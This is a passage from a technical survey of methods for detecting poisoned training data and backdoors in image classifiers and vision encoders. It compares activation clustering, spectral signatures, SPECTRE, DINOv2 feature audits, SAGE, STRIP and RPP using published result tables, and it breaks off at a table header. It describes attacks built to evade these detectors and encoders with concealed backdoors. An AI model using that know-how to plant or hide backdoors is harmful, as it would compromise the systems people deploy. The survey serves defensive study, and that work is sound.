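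The covariance estimate has to be robust because poison inflates an ordinary estimate in the direction that should stand out, and rescaling then hides that direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that all directions are equivalent after ordinary rescaling, so the poison's direction can be found only by chance. In one test with 250 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues removed none without rescaling, 119 with the ordinary covariance and 245 with the robust one.

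The estimator requires an extra assumption about the clean data. Its guarantee applies to features that follow a Gaussian distribution, and real features depart from this in their weaker directions. The choice of k therefore matters, because using too few directions may leave out the poison, while using too many includes those where the features aren't Gaussian. Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average score. They also identify the poisoned class by its highest average score, so this step selects a class even when none contains poison.

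In Hayase and colleagues' own comparison, a simple backdoor planted with 250 images worked 89.0% of the time. It worked 88.0% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and 0.1% after filtering with SPECTRE. They gave both methods the number of poisoned images, which a real owner would not know. Tran and colleagues had reported success with spectral signatures against the same number of poisoned images, so the outcome depends on details such as the classes and the trigger, as well as the amount of poison.

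### Later tests against more attacks

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared all three methods on a wider range of attacks in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, which proposed a rival detector. Each entry below gives the true positive rate / false positive rate in percent, averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
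|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – / 3.5 | – / 15.0 | – / 7.5 |
| BadNets, a visible patch | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.0 |
| Blend, a faint overlay | 65.6 / 3.6 | 91.8 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.0 |
| Trojan, a mislabelling attack | 0 / 3.5 | 18.0 / 4.5 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CL, a clean-label attack | 0 / 5.6 | 58.7 / 4.3 | 100 / 2.0 |
| WaNet, a trigger that varies by image | 94.8 / 3.8 | 87.2 / 48.0 | 88.7 / 22.7 |

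All three methods caught every BadNets image, so a developer who tested only against BadNets would have no reason to prefer one over another. On Blend, activation clustering's results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 46.4 points, which is what two runs that caught about 98% and one that caught nothing would produce. An owner who trains the model only once doesn't know whether the method caught nearly all of the poisoned images or none of them.

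The no-poison row matters most for certification. Spectral signatures discarded 15.0% of a clean dataset because the method removes a quota from every class regardless of the scores. A checker who allowed for 500 poisoned images in a class would remove 750 from each of the ten classes, which is 15% of the data. The number of removed images therefore depends on the checker's setting and is not evidence of poison. SPECTRE also removes a quota.

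SPECTRE did not outperform the older methods on every dataset. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it caught 98.4% of the BadNets poison but none of the WaNet poison, of which spectral signatures caught 54.0%. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets that an algorithm had condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE picked out the poison in some of these sets but could not separate it from the clean images on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues also note that poisoned and clean features can be harder to tell apart when little of the data is poisoned.

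### A medical-imaging test with clean controls

In September 2026 Tamang combined the two 2018 methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training. He poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images by adding a bright square and relabelling them as one target class. He also tested each dataset without poison, and repeated every test five times. The backdoor worked at least 91.7% of the time on average at every poisoning rate.

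The combined score gives equal weight to the image's spectral score, converted to a rank between 0 and 1 within its class, and to whether activation clustering flags the image (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The third column shows the poison's share of the target class, calculated from the class sizes.

| Dataset | Poison, whole set | Poison, target class | Clustering, true positive rate | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
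|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering flagged no clean images in any of the five clean runs or the five runs with 10% poison. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged none in three runs, but 1,731 images (3.46%) and 1,499 images (3.00%) in the other two. Tamang could not explain these false alarms. The counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a single CIFAR-10 class, so one clean class whose smaller cluster fell below the 35% limit would account for each.

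The same limit probably explains why clustering failed at 10% poison on CIFAR-10. At 5%, poison made up a third of the target class, just under the limit. At 10% it made up half, and the method flagged no image in any class in any run, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails at that rate, but the method's formula suggests a cause. When half the class is poison, the class average lies midway between the poisoned and clean images. The two groups are then about equally far from the average and differ only in which side of it they are on, a difference that squaring removes. Tran and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case.

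The smaller declines on the X-rays occur instead because converting scores to ranks gives every clean class its own top-ranked images that rank alongside the poison. Even if every poisoned X-ray outranked every clean one in its class, the AUROC could not exceed 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates. The measured values almost reach these limits, so the spectral method ranked the poison nearly perfectly within its class.

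Combining the methods added little to clustering. An image that clustering flags gets a combined score of at least 0.5, and any other image gets at most 0.5, so the flag largely determines the ranking. Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. In one run with 5% poison, this rule caught 61.7% of the poisoned X-rays, while clustering alone caught all of them. Neither flagged a clean image. The rule could not have caught more, because the target class held 235 poisoned images and its top 10% was only 145 images.

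### When poison does not form a separate group

Tamang's trigger was a bright, fixed square, the kind that all these methods detect best. They work only when the difference between poisoned and clean images dominates the class, and researchers soon found poison that doesn't differ this way. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images in each poisoned class. The spectral signatures method could flag 135 images per class, but it found none of the poison for most of the class pairs tested. Choosing 135 images at random would have found about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have been nearer the class average than most clean ones.

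Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested the assumption directly. They confirmed that six published attacks did produce separate groups, then designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, whose poison mixed with the clean images in feature space. With 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, the true positive rates were:

| Method | Six published attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
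|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.0–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

After SPECTRE removed its quota and the researchers retrained the model, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Their silhouette scores, calculated from the true groups, were 0.11 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues had measured similar scores in clean classes, though on other models.

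Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean data when they used the true labels to find the best straight boundary between the two. Their attacks also became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar check on three pairs of poisoned and genuine traffic signs. A linear classifier given the correct answers still labelled only 68% to 77% of the images correctly. The team reports that its own method, which looks for different patterns of variation instead of separate clusters, identified 95% of poisoned images. The three standard methods fail when the poison does not form a separate group, but other searches of the features may still find it.

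The loss of detection also varied with the model that supplied the features. The table's figures come from a small network, ResNet-20. In their broader comparison, Qi and colleagues used the larger ResNet-18, and SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison on CIFAR-10. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, however, and on the German traffic signs SPECTRE caught none of either poison even with the larger network.

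## How the choice of feature extractor changes the result

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE normally take their features from a classifier trained on the suspect data. This is a problem when the labels are false, because training shapes the features to fit the labels. If an attacker relabels 1,500 dog images as cats, a classifier that fits those labels has to give the dogs features like those of cats. An auditor who then looks for outliers among the images labeled as cats may miss the dogs.

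An auditor can instead use a feature extractor trained on other data, such as DINOv2, a public image encoder from Meta that learned from web images without labels. The auditor freezes the encoder's parameters and passes each suspect image through it once. This step doesn't use the suspect set's labels, so false labels cannot change the features.

### Comparing an image with its label

Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of feature extractor matters. They flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels with the label-only attack, then scored every image in two ways. Both scores use the image's features f_i, scaled to length 1, and its label in the suspect dataset, ỹ_i.

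The neighbour score is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[ỹ_j ≠ ỹ_i]

N_k(i) is the set of k images whose features are most similar to those of image i. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. With k = 20, an image labelled "cat" scores 0.7 if 14 of its neighbours have other labels. The score is a graded version of Deep k-NN, a detector from 2020 that flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

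The prototype score compares the image with the average of each class:

p(i) = max_c ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩ − ⟨f_i, μ_ỹᵢ⟩

Here μ_c is the average of the features of all images labelled c, rescaled to length 1, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which measures similarity. If an image labelled "cat" has a similarity of 0.62 to the cat average and 0.71 to the dog average, the highest of any class, it scores 0.09. An image scores 0 if it is most similar to its own class average, as about 92% of the images were.

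False labels affect the class averages even with a frozen encoder. In the dog-and-cat attack, 1,499 of the flipped images were labeled "cat" and made up about 23% of that class. Dey and Islam therefore also tried a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the average.

### The same scores on different features

The comparison applied the same scores to features from four models. Two were ResNet-32 classifiers, one trained on the poisoned labels and the other on the correct labels, which no real auditor would have. The other two were a small and a larger version of DINOv2.

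On the dog-and-cat attack, the neighbour score's AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned classifier, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.967 with the small DINOv2 and to 0.995 with the classifier trained on correct labels. The table gives the AUPRC, for which random guessing would score 0.03.

| Source of features | Neighbour, truck→deer | Neighbour, dog→cat | Trimmed prototype, truck→deer | Trimmed prototype, dog→cat |
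|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Classifier, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The classifier trained on correct labels matters most for interpreting these results. Its features were the best of all, better even than those of the large public encoder, so the small classifier trained on false labels had worse features because it fit those labels, not because of its size.

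The poisoned classifier's loss on each image still gives some evidence of flipped labels, because they are harder to fit and tend to have a higher loss. Ranking images by loss gave an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog-and-cat attack, compared with 0.546 for the neighbour score on the same classifier's features. The loss ranking was far less accurate than the result with DINOv2.

### Clean images lost and attack success after retraining

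Dey and Islam next counted how many clean images an auditor would have to delete to catch at least 90% of the poison. The prototype audit in this table uses the trimmed score and the small DINOv2 model.

| Audit | Clean images deleted, truck→deer | Clean images deleted, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype audit | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Not reached |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
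| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Not reached |
| Loss of the poisoned classifier | 14,382 | 29,393 |

On dogs and cats, SPECTRE had caught 84.9% of the poison and spectral signatures 76.4% after deleting half of every class.

SPECTRE deletes so many clean images in large part because it runs without the attacker's target class as an input. It deletes the same share of every class, and in the truck-and-deer attack nearly all the clean images it removed must have come from the nine classes other than deer. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the target class in the dog-and-cat attack, it caught 82.8% of the poison and deleted only 1,739 clean images. That is close to the prototype audit's result, though a real auditor would not know the target class.

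They also retrained the classifier on the images that each audit kept. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack and audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer, no audit | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck→deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog→cat, no audit | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
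| Dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog→cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

The prototype audit removed the truck-and-deer backdoor almost completely. It only partly removed the dog-and-cat backdoor, because the error remained more common than the 6.1% rate for a classifier trained on correct labels. Two other attacks, from cars to trucks and from cats to dogs, still succeeded about a quarter of the time after the audit.

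The overlap between classes in DINOv2's features may explain the difference. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the other class's label and still have a neighbour score of 0.5 or less. They found 265 dogs that could pass as cats, 82 cats that could pass as dogs, 72 cars that could pass as trucks and no trucks that could pass as deer. Among the three overlapping pairs, the count did not predict how much of the attack would survive. The contrast with non-overlapping pairs also rests on a single case, because Dey and Islam attacked only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that had a count of zero.

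The 90% comparison also requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a real auditor could not choose that cut-off. An auditor could instead delete every image with a neighbour score above 0.5, a rule that caught 91.3% of the poison in the truck-and-deer attack and 67.7% in the dog-and-cat attack. Dey and Islam did not test such a threshold for the trimmed prototype score. In the retraining experiment, they used that score to delete as many images as the neighbour rule flagged.

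The frozen encoder is also faster. Passing all 50,000 images through the small DINOv2 took 278 seconds, compared with 3,372 seconds to train the classifier. SPECTRE needs a trained classifier before it can score anything, so auditing and retraining take about as long as two training runs. With DINOv2, they take as long as 1.08 training runs.

### Checks that need a model trained on the poison

Frozen features do not suit every check. Dey and Islam also ran activation clustering on the images labelled "cat" in the dog-and-cat attack. Its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned classifier's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's.

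Activation clustering looks for a smaller group within each class, not for images that don't match their labels. According to Dey and Islam, the poisoned classifier creates this group because it has learned the trigger, while DINOv2 has not learned to respond to it. With DINOv2, the images labelled "cat" split almost evenly, 47.7% to 52.3%.

The AUROC of 0.122 is evidence against their conclusion that this split is unrelated to the poison, since an unrelated split would give 0.5. It means that the flipped dogs usually ranked as less suspicious than the real cats. The most likely reason is that the method treats the smaller cluster as suspect, and most of the dogs ended up in the larger one. The clusters are so close in size that a small change in the data could reverse the result.

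In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with visible triggers. They studied transfer learning, in which a developer trains only a few new layers on top of an existing encoder. They used a clean encoder but poisoned 20% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class. They then trained the new layers on this data and ran the standard detectors on the resulting features.

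| Method | BadNets, true / false positive rate | Blend, true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 71.9% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 6.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% / 37.2% | 64.5% / 36.8% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% / 37.9% | 29.4% / 37.7% |

SPECTRE flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, where the classifier trained from scratch on the poisoned data, all three methods had caught every BadNets image. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features and saw a clear boundary between poisoned and clean images when they retrained the whole network. The boundary blurred or disappeared when they trained only the new layers, because those layers can only transform the fixed encoder's output.

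An auditor therefore has to choose a feature extractor that suits the check. The features should come from a model that never learned the labels when the aim is to find labels that don't fit their images, and from a model that has learned the poison when the aim is to find a separate group within a class. Neither combination covers every attack. Dey and Islam tested their frozen-feature audit only on label-only poison, where many of the labels are plainly wrong.

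### Clean-label poison and pretrained features

Clean-label poison is harder to detect with a label comparison because the label looks correct to a person. The comparison can succeed only if the attacker's small changes to the image have shifted its features towards another class. Such changes often do. For example, an attacker who wants a particular frog classified as a ship may alter images of ships until a model's features for them resemble the frog's. Whether the shift also appears in the auditor's extractor depends on the attack and on the features.

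De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tried to make the movement easier to see by using many layers of a pretrained network instead of only the last. Their method reads the network's batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through them. Each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to a different visual pattern. The method works as follows:

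1. For each image, record the mean and variance of every channel at every batch-normalisation layer.
2. Calculate the same statistics over all the images that share a label.
3. Measure the distance between the image's statistics and those of each class.
4. Delete the image if the nearest class differs from its label.

For image x and class y, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σ_i γ_i [β · s(μ_i(x), μ_i(y)) + (1 − β) · s(σ_i²(x), σ_i²(y))]

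where μ_i and σ_i² are the lists of channel means and variances at layer i, and s is one minus the cosine similarity. The weights γ_i set the importance of each layer, and β sets the balance between means and variances.

De Gaspari and colleagues tested their method on a small CIFAR-10 training set, with 50 images per class before poisoning, against three attacks that each target a single picture. They counted only cases in which the attack worked without a defence, and averaged the results over four network designs. Feature collision, the attack from the dog-and-fish experiments, succeeded 2.9% of the time against their method and 8.4% against Deep k-NN. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded 4.0% of the time against their method and 47.7% against Deep k-NN. Bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target picture's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded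 4.2% of the time against their method and 66.1% against Deep k-NN.

These figures measure whether the attack still worked, not how much poison remained. De Gaspari and colleagues report that the poisoned images their method missed had no effect on the model. The training set is therefore safer to use, but it still contains poison. Their extractor was also well suited to the task because it was trained on other CIFAR-10 images of the same ten classes. A second extractor, trained on a larger collection with the same classes, gave similar results. Neither experiment tested the method on classes that the extractor had never seen.

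### Starting from a few verified examples

The auditor in *SAGE* starts with a few images from the suspect set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, and flags other images that resemble the poisoned ones. It doesn't compare images with their labels. The standard setup for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in all.

The extractor is a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate set of small photographs in 100 classes. During training, the network has to predict an image's class from its similarity to a reference group of labelled images, which pushes images of the same class close together. To audit a dataset, the auditor freezes the extractor and applies the same calculation to the verified images. For a suspect image with features z_i, the estimated probability of poison is

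ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j))

The sums run over the verified images. g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The auditor deletes the image if ĝ_i is at least 0.5.

With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, the auditor deletes an image only if it is noticeably more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. If the image is equally similar to both poisoned examples, and equally similar to all the clean ones, the first similarity must exceed the second by at least ln(10)/τ. With τ at 13, one of the values that *SAGE* reports, that difference is about 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

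The experiments used feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, each with 500 poisoned images and three limits on how much the attacker could alter an image. On average, *SAGE* caught 480 to 500 of the poisoned images and deleted 272 to 506 clean ones, a false positive rate of about 0.5% to 1%. Deep k-NN caught 19 to 219 poisoned images and deleted about 187 clean ones in every setting. After cleaning with *SAGE*, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

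The results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, *SAGE* caught 126 of 250 poisoned images. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, but that is a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials. Four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 89.7% of the time without a defence and between 13.1% and 46.2% after cleaning.

The choice of clean examples affected the results more than their number. With two verified clean images per class, *SAGE* found most of the poison after seeing two poisoned examples, and it deleted about 180 to 220 clean images. With clean examples chosen at random, it needed about five poisoned examples to find a similar amount, and it deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. The paper's main results for the same attacks show 347 to 506 clean deletions with balanced examples, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Random selection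 deleted several times as many clean images as either set of balanced results.

The reason may be that a small random sample of clean images can miss whole classes. If an auditor draws 20 clean images at random from ten equally common classes, the chance that a given class has none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so on average 1.2 classes are missing. Clean images from a missing class have no close clean match to lower their scores. The problem should be worst in the class that the attacker altered, because the verified poisoned images come from that class too. For example, if the attacker altered ships and the sample contains no clean ship, ordinary ships will look like poison.

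*SAGE* cleans a dataset after someone has found a confirmed poisoned example, which limits its use for certifying a dataset with no known poison. When 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who made no mistakes would have to inspect about 200 images on average to find two poisoned ones. According to *SAGE*, inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment missed more than 86% of clean-label poison. At that rate, an inspector would have to look at more than 1,400 images. The two examples might also come from the same attack, while poison of a different kind from a second attack remained in the set.

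### Trusting the extractor

All the methods that use pretrained features assume that the extractor is sound. Dey and Islam identify a limitation that exists even without an attacker. DINOv2 already represents images like those in CIFAR-10 well, and without any training on CIFAR-10 it can classify 96.3% of the pictures correctly by comparing them with their neighbours. Medical scans, satellite photographs or factory inspection pictures might not form such clear groups, and Dey and Islam did not test any. *SAGE* gives a similar warning about medical images.

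The extractor might also contain its own backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a poisoned encoder to a public platform, and a dishonest provider who plants the same trigger in both the encoder and the training data it supplies. In their tests of the combined attack on German traffic signs, the trigger worked at least 98.6% of the time when the developer used no defence.

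An audit could in principle also fail if its encoder has a backdoor with the same trigger as the poisoned data. Suppose a poisoned image shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker and is labeled "speed limit". A clean encoder would place the image among the stop signs, where its label looks wrong, but an encoder with a backdoor for that sticker could place it among the speed-limit signs, where the label looks right. No experiment found so far measures this effect on an audit. The backdoor would not hide label-only poison in the same way, because those images contain no trigger.

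Good performance on ordinary images does not rule out such a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) lists normal behaviour on clean images among the attacker's aims. Checking for the backdoor directly can also be difficult, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes, because many detectors rely on the encoder's original training images, which a third party often cannot obtain.

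Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested several checks on encoders with a concealed backdoor that becomes active only after the user trains the encoder further on clean data. They planted the backdoor in copies of several public encoders, including DINOv2. After further training of the DINOv2 copies, the trigger switched about 40% of eligible pictures to the attacker's class, on both tissue slides and aerial photographs. A familiar model name on a download is therefore not enough to show that the encoder is clean, though the experiment gives no reason to suspect the DINOv2 weights that Meta released.

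Neural Cleanse and DECREE, two detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, flagged none of five encoders of another design, ResNet-50, that had the concealed backdoor. After further training activated the backdoor, Neural Cleanse flagged one model in five and DECREE none. Even in that model, the attacker's class was not among the five that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious. Five encoders is a small sample. A detector that catches 45% of such encoders would miss all five about one time in 20.

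Another detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five backdoored copies of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It also repaired them, reducing attack success to 2.15% and keeping clean accuracy at 95.07%. It works only on CLIP, so it cannot check DINOv2 for backdoors.

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can anticipate the user's task. When they switched from house-number digits to handwritten ones, the share of eligible pictures that the trigger changed fell from 45.2% to about 1%. A supplier who provides both the encoder and the dataset could easily anticipate the task. The effect on a frozen encoder is less clear, because the backdoor may never activate if the auditor doesn't train the encoder further. Jin and colleagues did not test such an audit.

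Some defences rely on further public models, which the auditor must then trust too. *DEFUSE* (2026), for example, uses models such as DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to look for poisoned inputs to a suspect encoder. An auditor could also repeat an audit with encoders from unrelated developers and examine the images on which the encoders disagree. The two versions of DINOv2 that Dey and Islam used gave consistent results, but both came from the same developer, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the encoder is clean.

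Someone who trains their own extractor doesn't have to trust somebody else's model, but still has to trust the training images. Training the extractor in *SAGE* on the 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

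## Functions that score each training example

Other detection functions examine one image at a time. Most train a classifier on the suspect data, as the feature audits do, and then measure either whether its prediction stays the same when the image is damaged or how easily it learned the image's label.

### Predictions that survive damage to the image

An attacker wants the trigger to work on many different pictures, so a backdoored model usually responds to the trigger whatever else the picture shows. Its prediction for an ordinary picture depends on more of the content and changes more easily.

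STRIP, a detector from 2019, tests this by blending the suspect image with several clean pictures in turn. Its score is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread across the classes:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_k p_k(n) log₂ p_k(n)

Here p_k(n) is the probability the model gives class k for the nth of N blends. With ten classes, the entropy is 3.32 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly and 0.11 bits if it puts 99% on one class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The checker scores some clean images, sets a threshold that few of them fall below, and flags any suspect image that scores below it.

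Lin and colleagues found that STRIP caught 98.5% of BadNets poison on balanced CIFAR-10, but only 13.3% of WaNet poison and no Narcissus poison. In the WaNet test it also flagged 29.9% of the clean images, so a flagged image was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, which STRIP probably destroys when it blends images together.

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values instead. It scores each image by the share of multiplied copies that keep the original prediction, and flags the image if its score is above a chosen threshold. In the same tests, SCALE-UP caught all the BadNets poison but also flagged 19.3% of the clean images, because some clean predictions also stay the same when the pixel values are multiplied. It caught 45.1% of the poison from Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor.

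### Training loss and label confidence

An image's training loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the image's label. The loss falls as p rises, from 3.0 when p is 0.05 to 0.11 when p is 0.9, so ranking images from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest p. Confident Learning, which Dey and Islam compared with their own audit, sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the model's average confidence in that class across the images labeled with it. It flags an image if the model's confidence in a class other than the image's label exceeds that class's threshold.

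Poison can make the loss either high or low. In Dey and Islam's tests, flipped labels tended to raise the loss. But a trigger is often easier to learn than the normal content of a class, so a backdoored image can have an unusually low loss early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore treats low early loss as suspicious. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ABL caught 86.4% of BadNets poison and 1.8% of Narcissus poison.

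A checker who doesn't know the attack doesn't know whether to inspect the examples with the lowest loss or the highest. Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-10 images random false labels, then used the low-loss rule, which treats low-loss images as suspicious, to choose the 1,000 least suspicious images. The chosen set held about 4.5 times as much poison as a random selection, so roughly 90% of it was mislabelled.

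### Training a model to separate the poison

ASSET and confusion training change the training itself so that clean and poisoned images respond differently. Both need a clean reference set.

ASSET lowers the model's loss on the reference set while raising it on the suspect set. Clean suspect images resemble the reference images, so the two effects largely cancel for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the reference set, so their loss should rise, and ASSET flags the images with the highest loss. Against Narcissus, it caught 92.1% of the poison and flagged 4.3% of the clean images. It did worse against Adap-Patch, an attack built to evade detection in feature space, catching 55.7% of the poison and flagging 21.3% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues point out that when poison is rare, many of the small batches ASSET processes contain none, which makes it hard to decide how many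 images to flag in each.

Qi and colleagues proposed confusion training as an alternative to the three feature audits they compared. It mixes randomly labelled clean images into the training data. These disrupt the normal link between an image's content and its class, but they don't contain the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's class survives. The method then checks whether the confused model still predicts each image's given label, and treats a match as suspicious. It caught 93.9% of BadNets poison and 22.1% of Narcissus poison. Narcissus images carry correct-looking labels, and confusion training also flagged 17.5% of the clean images in that test, so the random labels had evidently not broken every normal link.

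### RPP's score and threshold

Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), Lin and colleagues' own detector, gives an image x the score

ΔP(x) = E_ε ‖p(x) − p(x + ε)‖_∞, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and ε is noise added independently to each pixel with standard deviation σ. The norm ‖ ‖_∞ gives the largest change in any class's probability, and E_ε is the average over the noise. In practice, RPP averages over three noisy copies.

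Suppose the model gives a clean image a 0.90 probability of being a cat, and gives three noisy copies 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60. If no other class's probability changes by more, the changes are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.30, and the image's score is their average, 0.50. A poisoned image whose probability for the attacker's class falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.05, which is suspicious because it is low.

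The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranks of reference scores to control error rates. Esfandiari and colleagues' Conformal Separability Test also draws on it. The checker works as follows:

1. Score n clean reference images with the same classifier.
2. Choose a significance level α.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈α(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
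4. Flag every suspect image that scores at or below it.

With 100 reference images and α at 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being flagged is 6/101, or 5.9%. Lin and colleagues give the general limit as α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% here.

That limit applies to the average over many reference sets. Across individual sets of 100 images, the actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points and exceeds 10% for about 6% of sets. Lin and colleagues tested the limit by drawing 300 reference sets from 1,000 clean images. They report 95th-percentile false positive rates of 4.0% to 5.5%, but the theory predicts about 10%, so these figures may be averages.

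The limit also assumes that reference images and clean suspect images are interchangeable, which is not quite true because the classifier trained on the suspect images but not on the reference images. A classifier is usually more confident about images from its training set, which could make its predictions for them more stable and so make RPP more likely to flag them. In the comparison on balanced CIFAR-10, the false positive rate exceeded 6% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. The test with 300 reference sets could not reveal this problem because it used only images kept out of training.

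### The detection guarantee

Lin and colleagues describe RPP as the first certified detector of poisoned training examples. Their theorem promises detection if the trigger is large enough:

‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)]

The trigger's size, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. p is the probability the model gives the attacker's class when the image carries the trigger. p̄ is an upper limit on the share of the image's noisy copies that the model assigns to that class without the trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, which Lin and colleagues set to the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve.

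The proof starts from the overlap that noise creates between the original and triggered images. If this overlap is large, the model cannot classify their noisy copies very differently. The share of noisy triggered copies that the model assigns to the attacker's class is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the image's score is at least p minus that share.

This is a lower limit on the score, but RPP flags an image only if its score is low. The proof therefore shows that every flagged image must satisfy the size condition, but not that every image satisfying the condition will be flagged.

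For example, let σ be 1, p be 0.99, p̄ be 0.05 and the threshold be 0.5. The formula then gives a minimum trigger size of 1.62. At size 1, at most 26% of the noisy triggered copies can go to the attacker's class, so the score is at least 0.73 and RPP misses the image. At size 2, that limit rises to 64%, so the score is at least 0.35. This bound allows a score of 0.4, which RPP would flag, but also 0.8, which it would miss. The theorem therefore states that detection is guaranteed at size 2, but its proof doesn't show this.

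Even with a corrected proof, the formula would be of limited use to an auditor because it requires the size of the trigger and the attacker's class, which nobody inspecting an unknown dataset would know. The results that the paper reports as certification are detection rates measured on triggers of size 0.8 or more, so they are evidence that RPP often works, but not that the guarantee holds.

### Results against ten attacks

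Lin and colleagues tested RPP and twelve other detectors on the ten backdoors they planted in balanced CIFAR-10. The table gives each detector's averages over the ten attacks, calculated from the results for each attack, and its lowest true positive rate.

| Detector | What it examines | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate | Lowest true positive rate |
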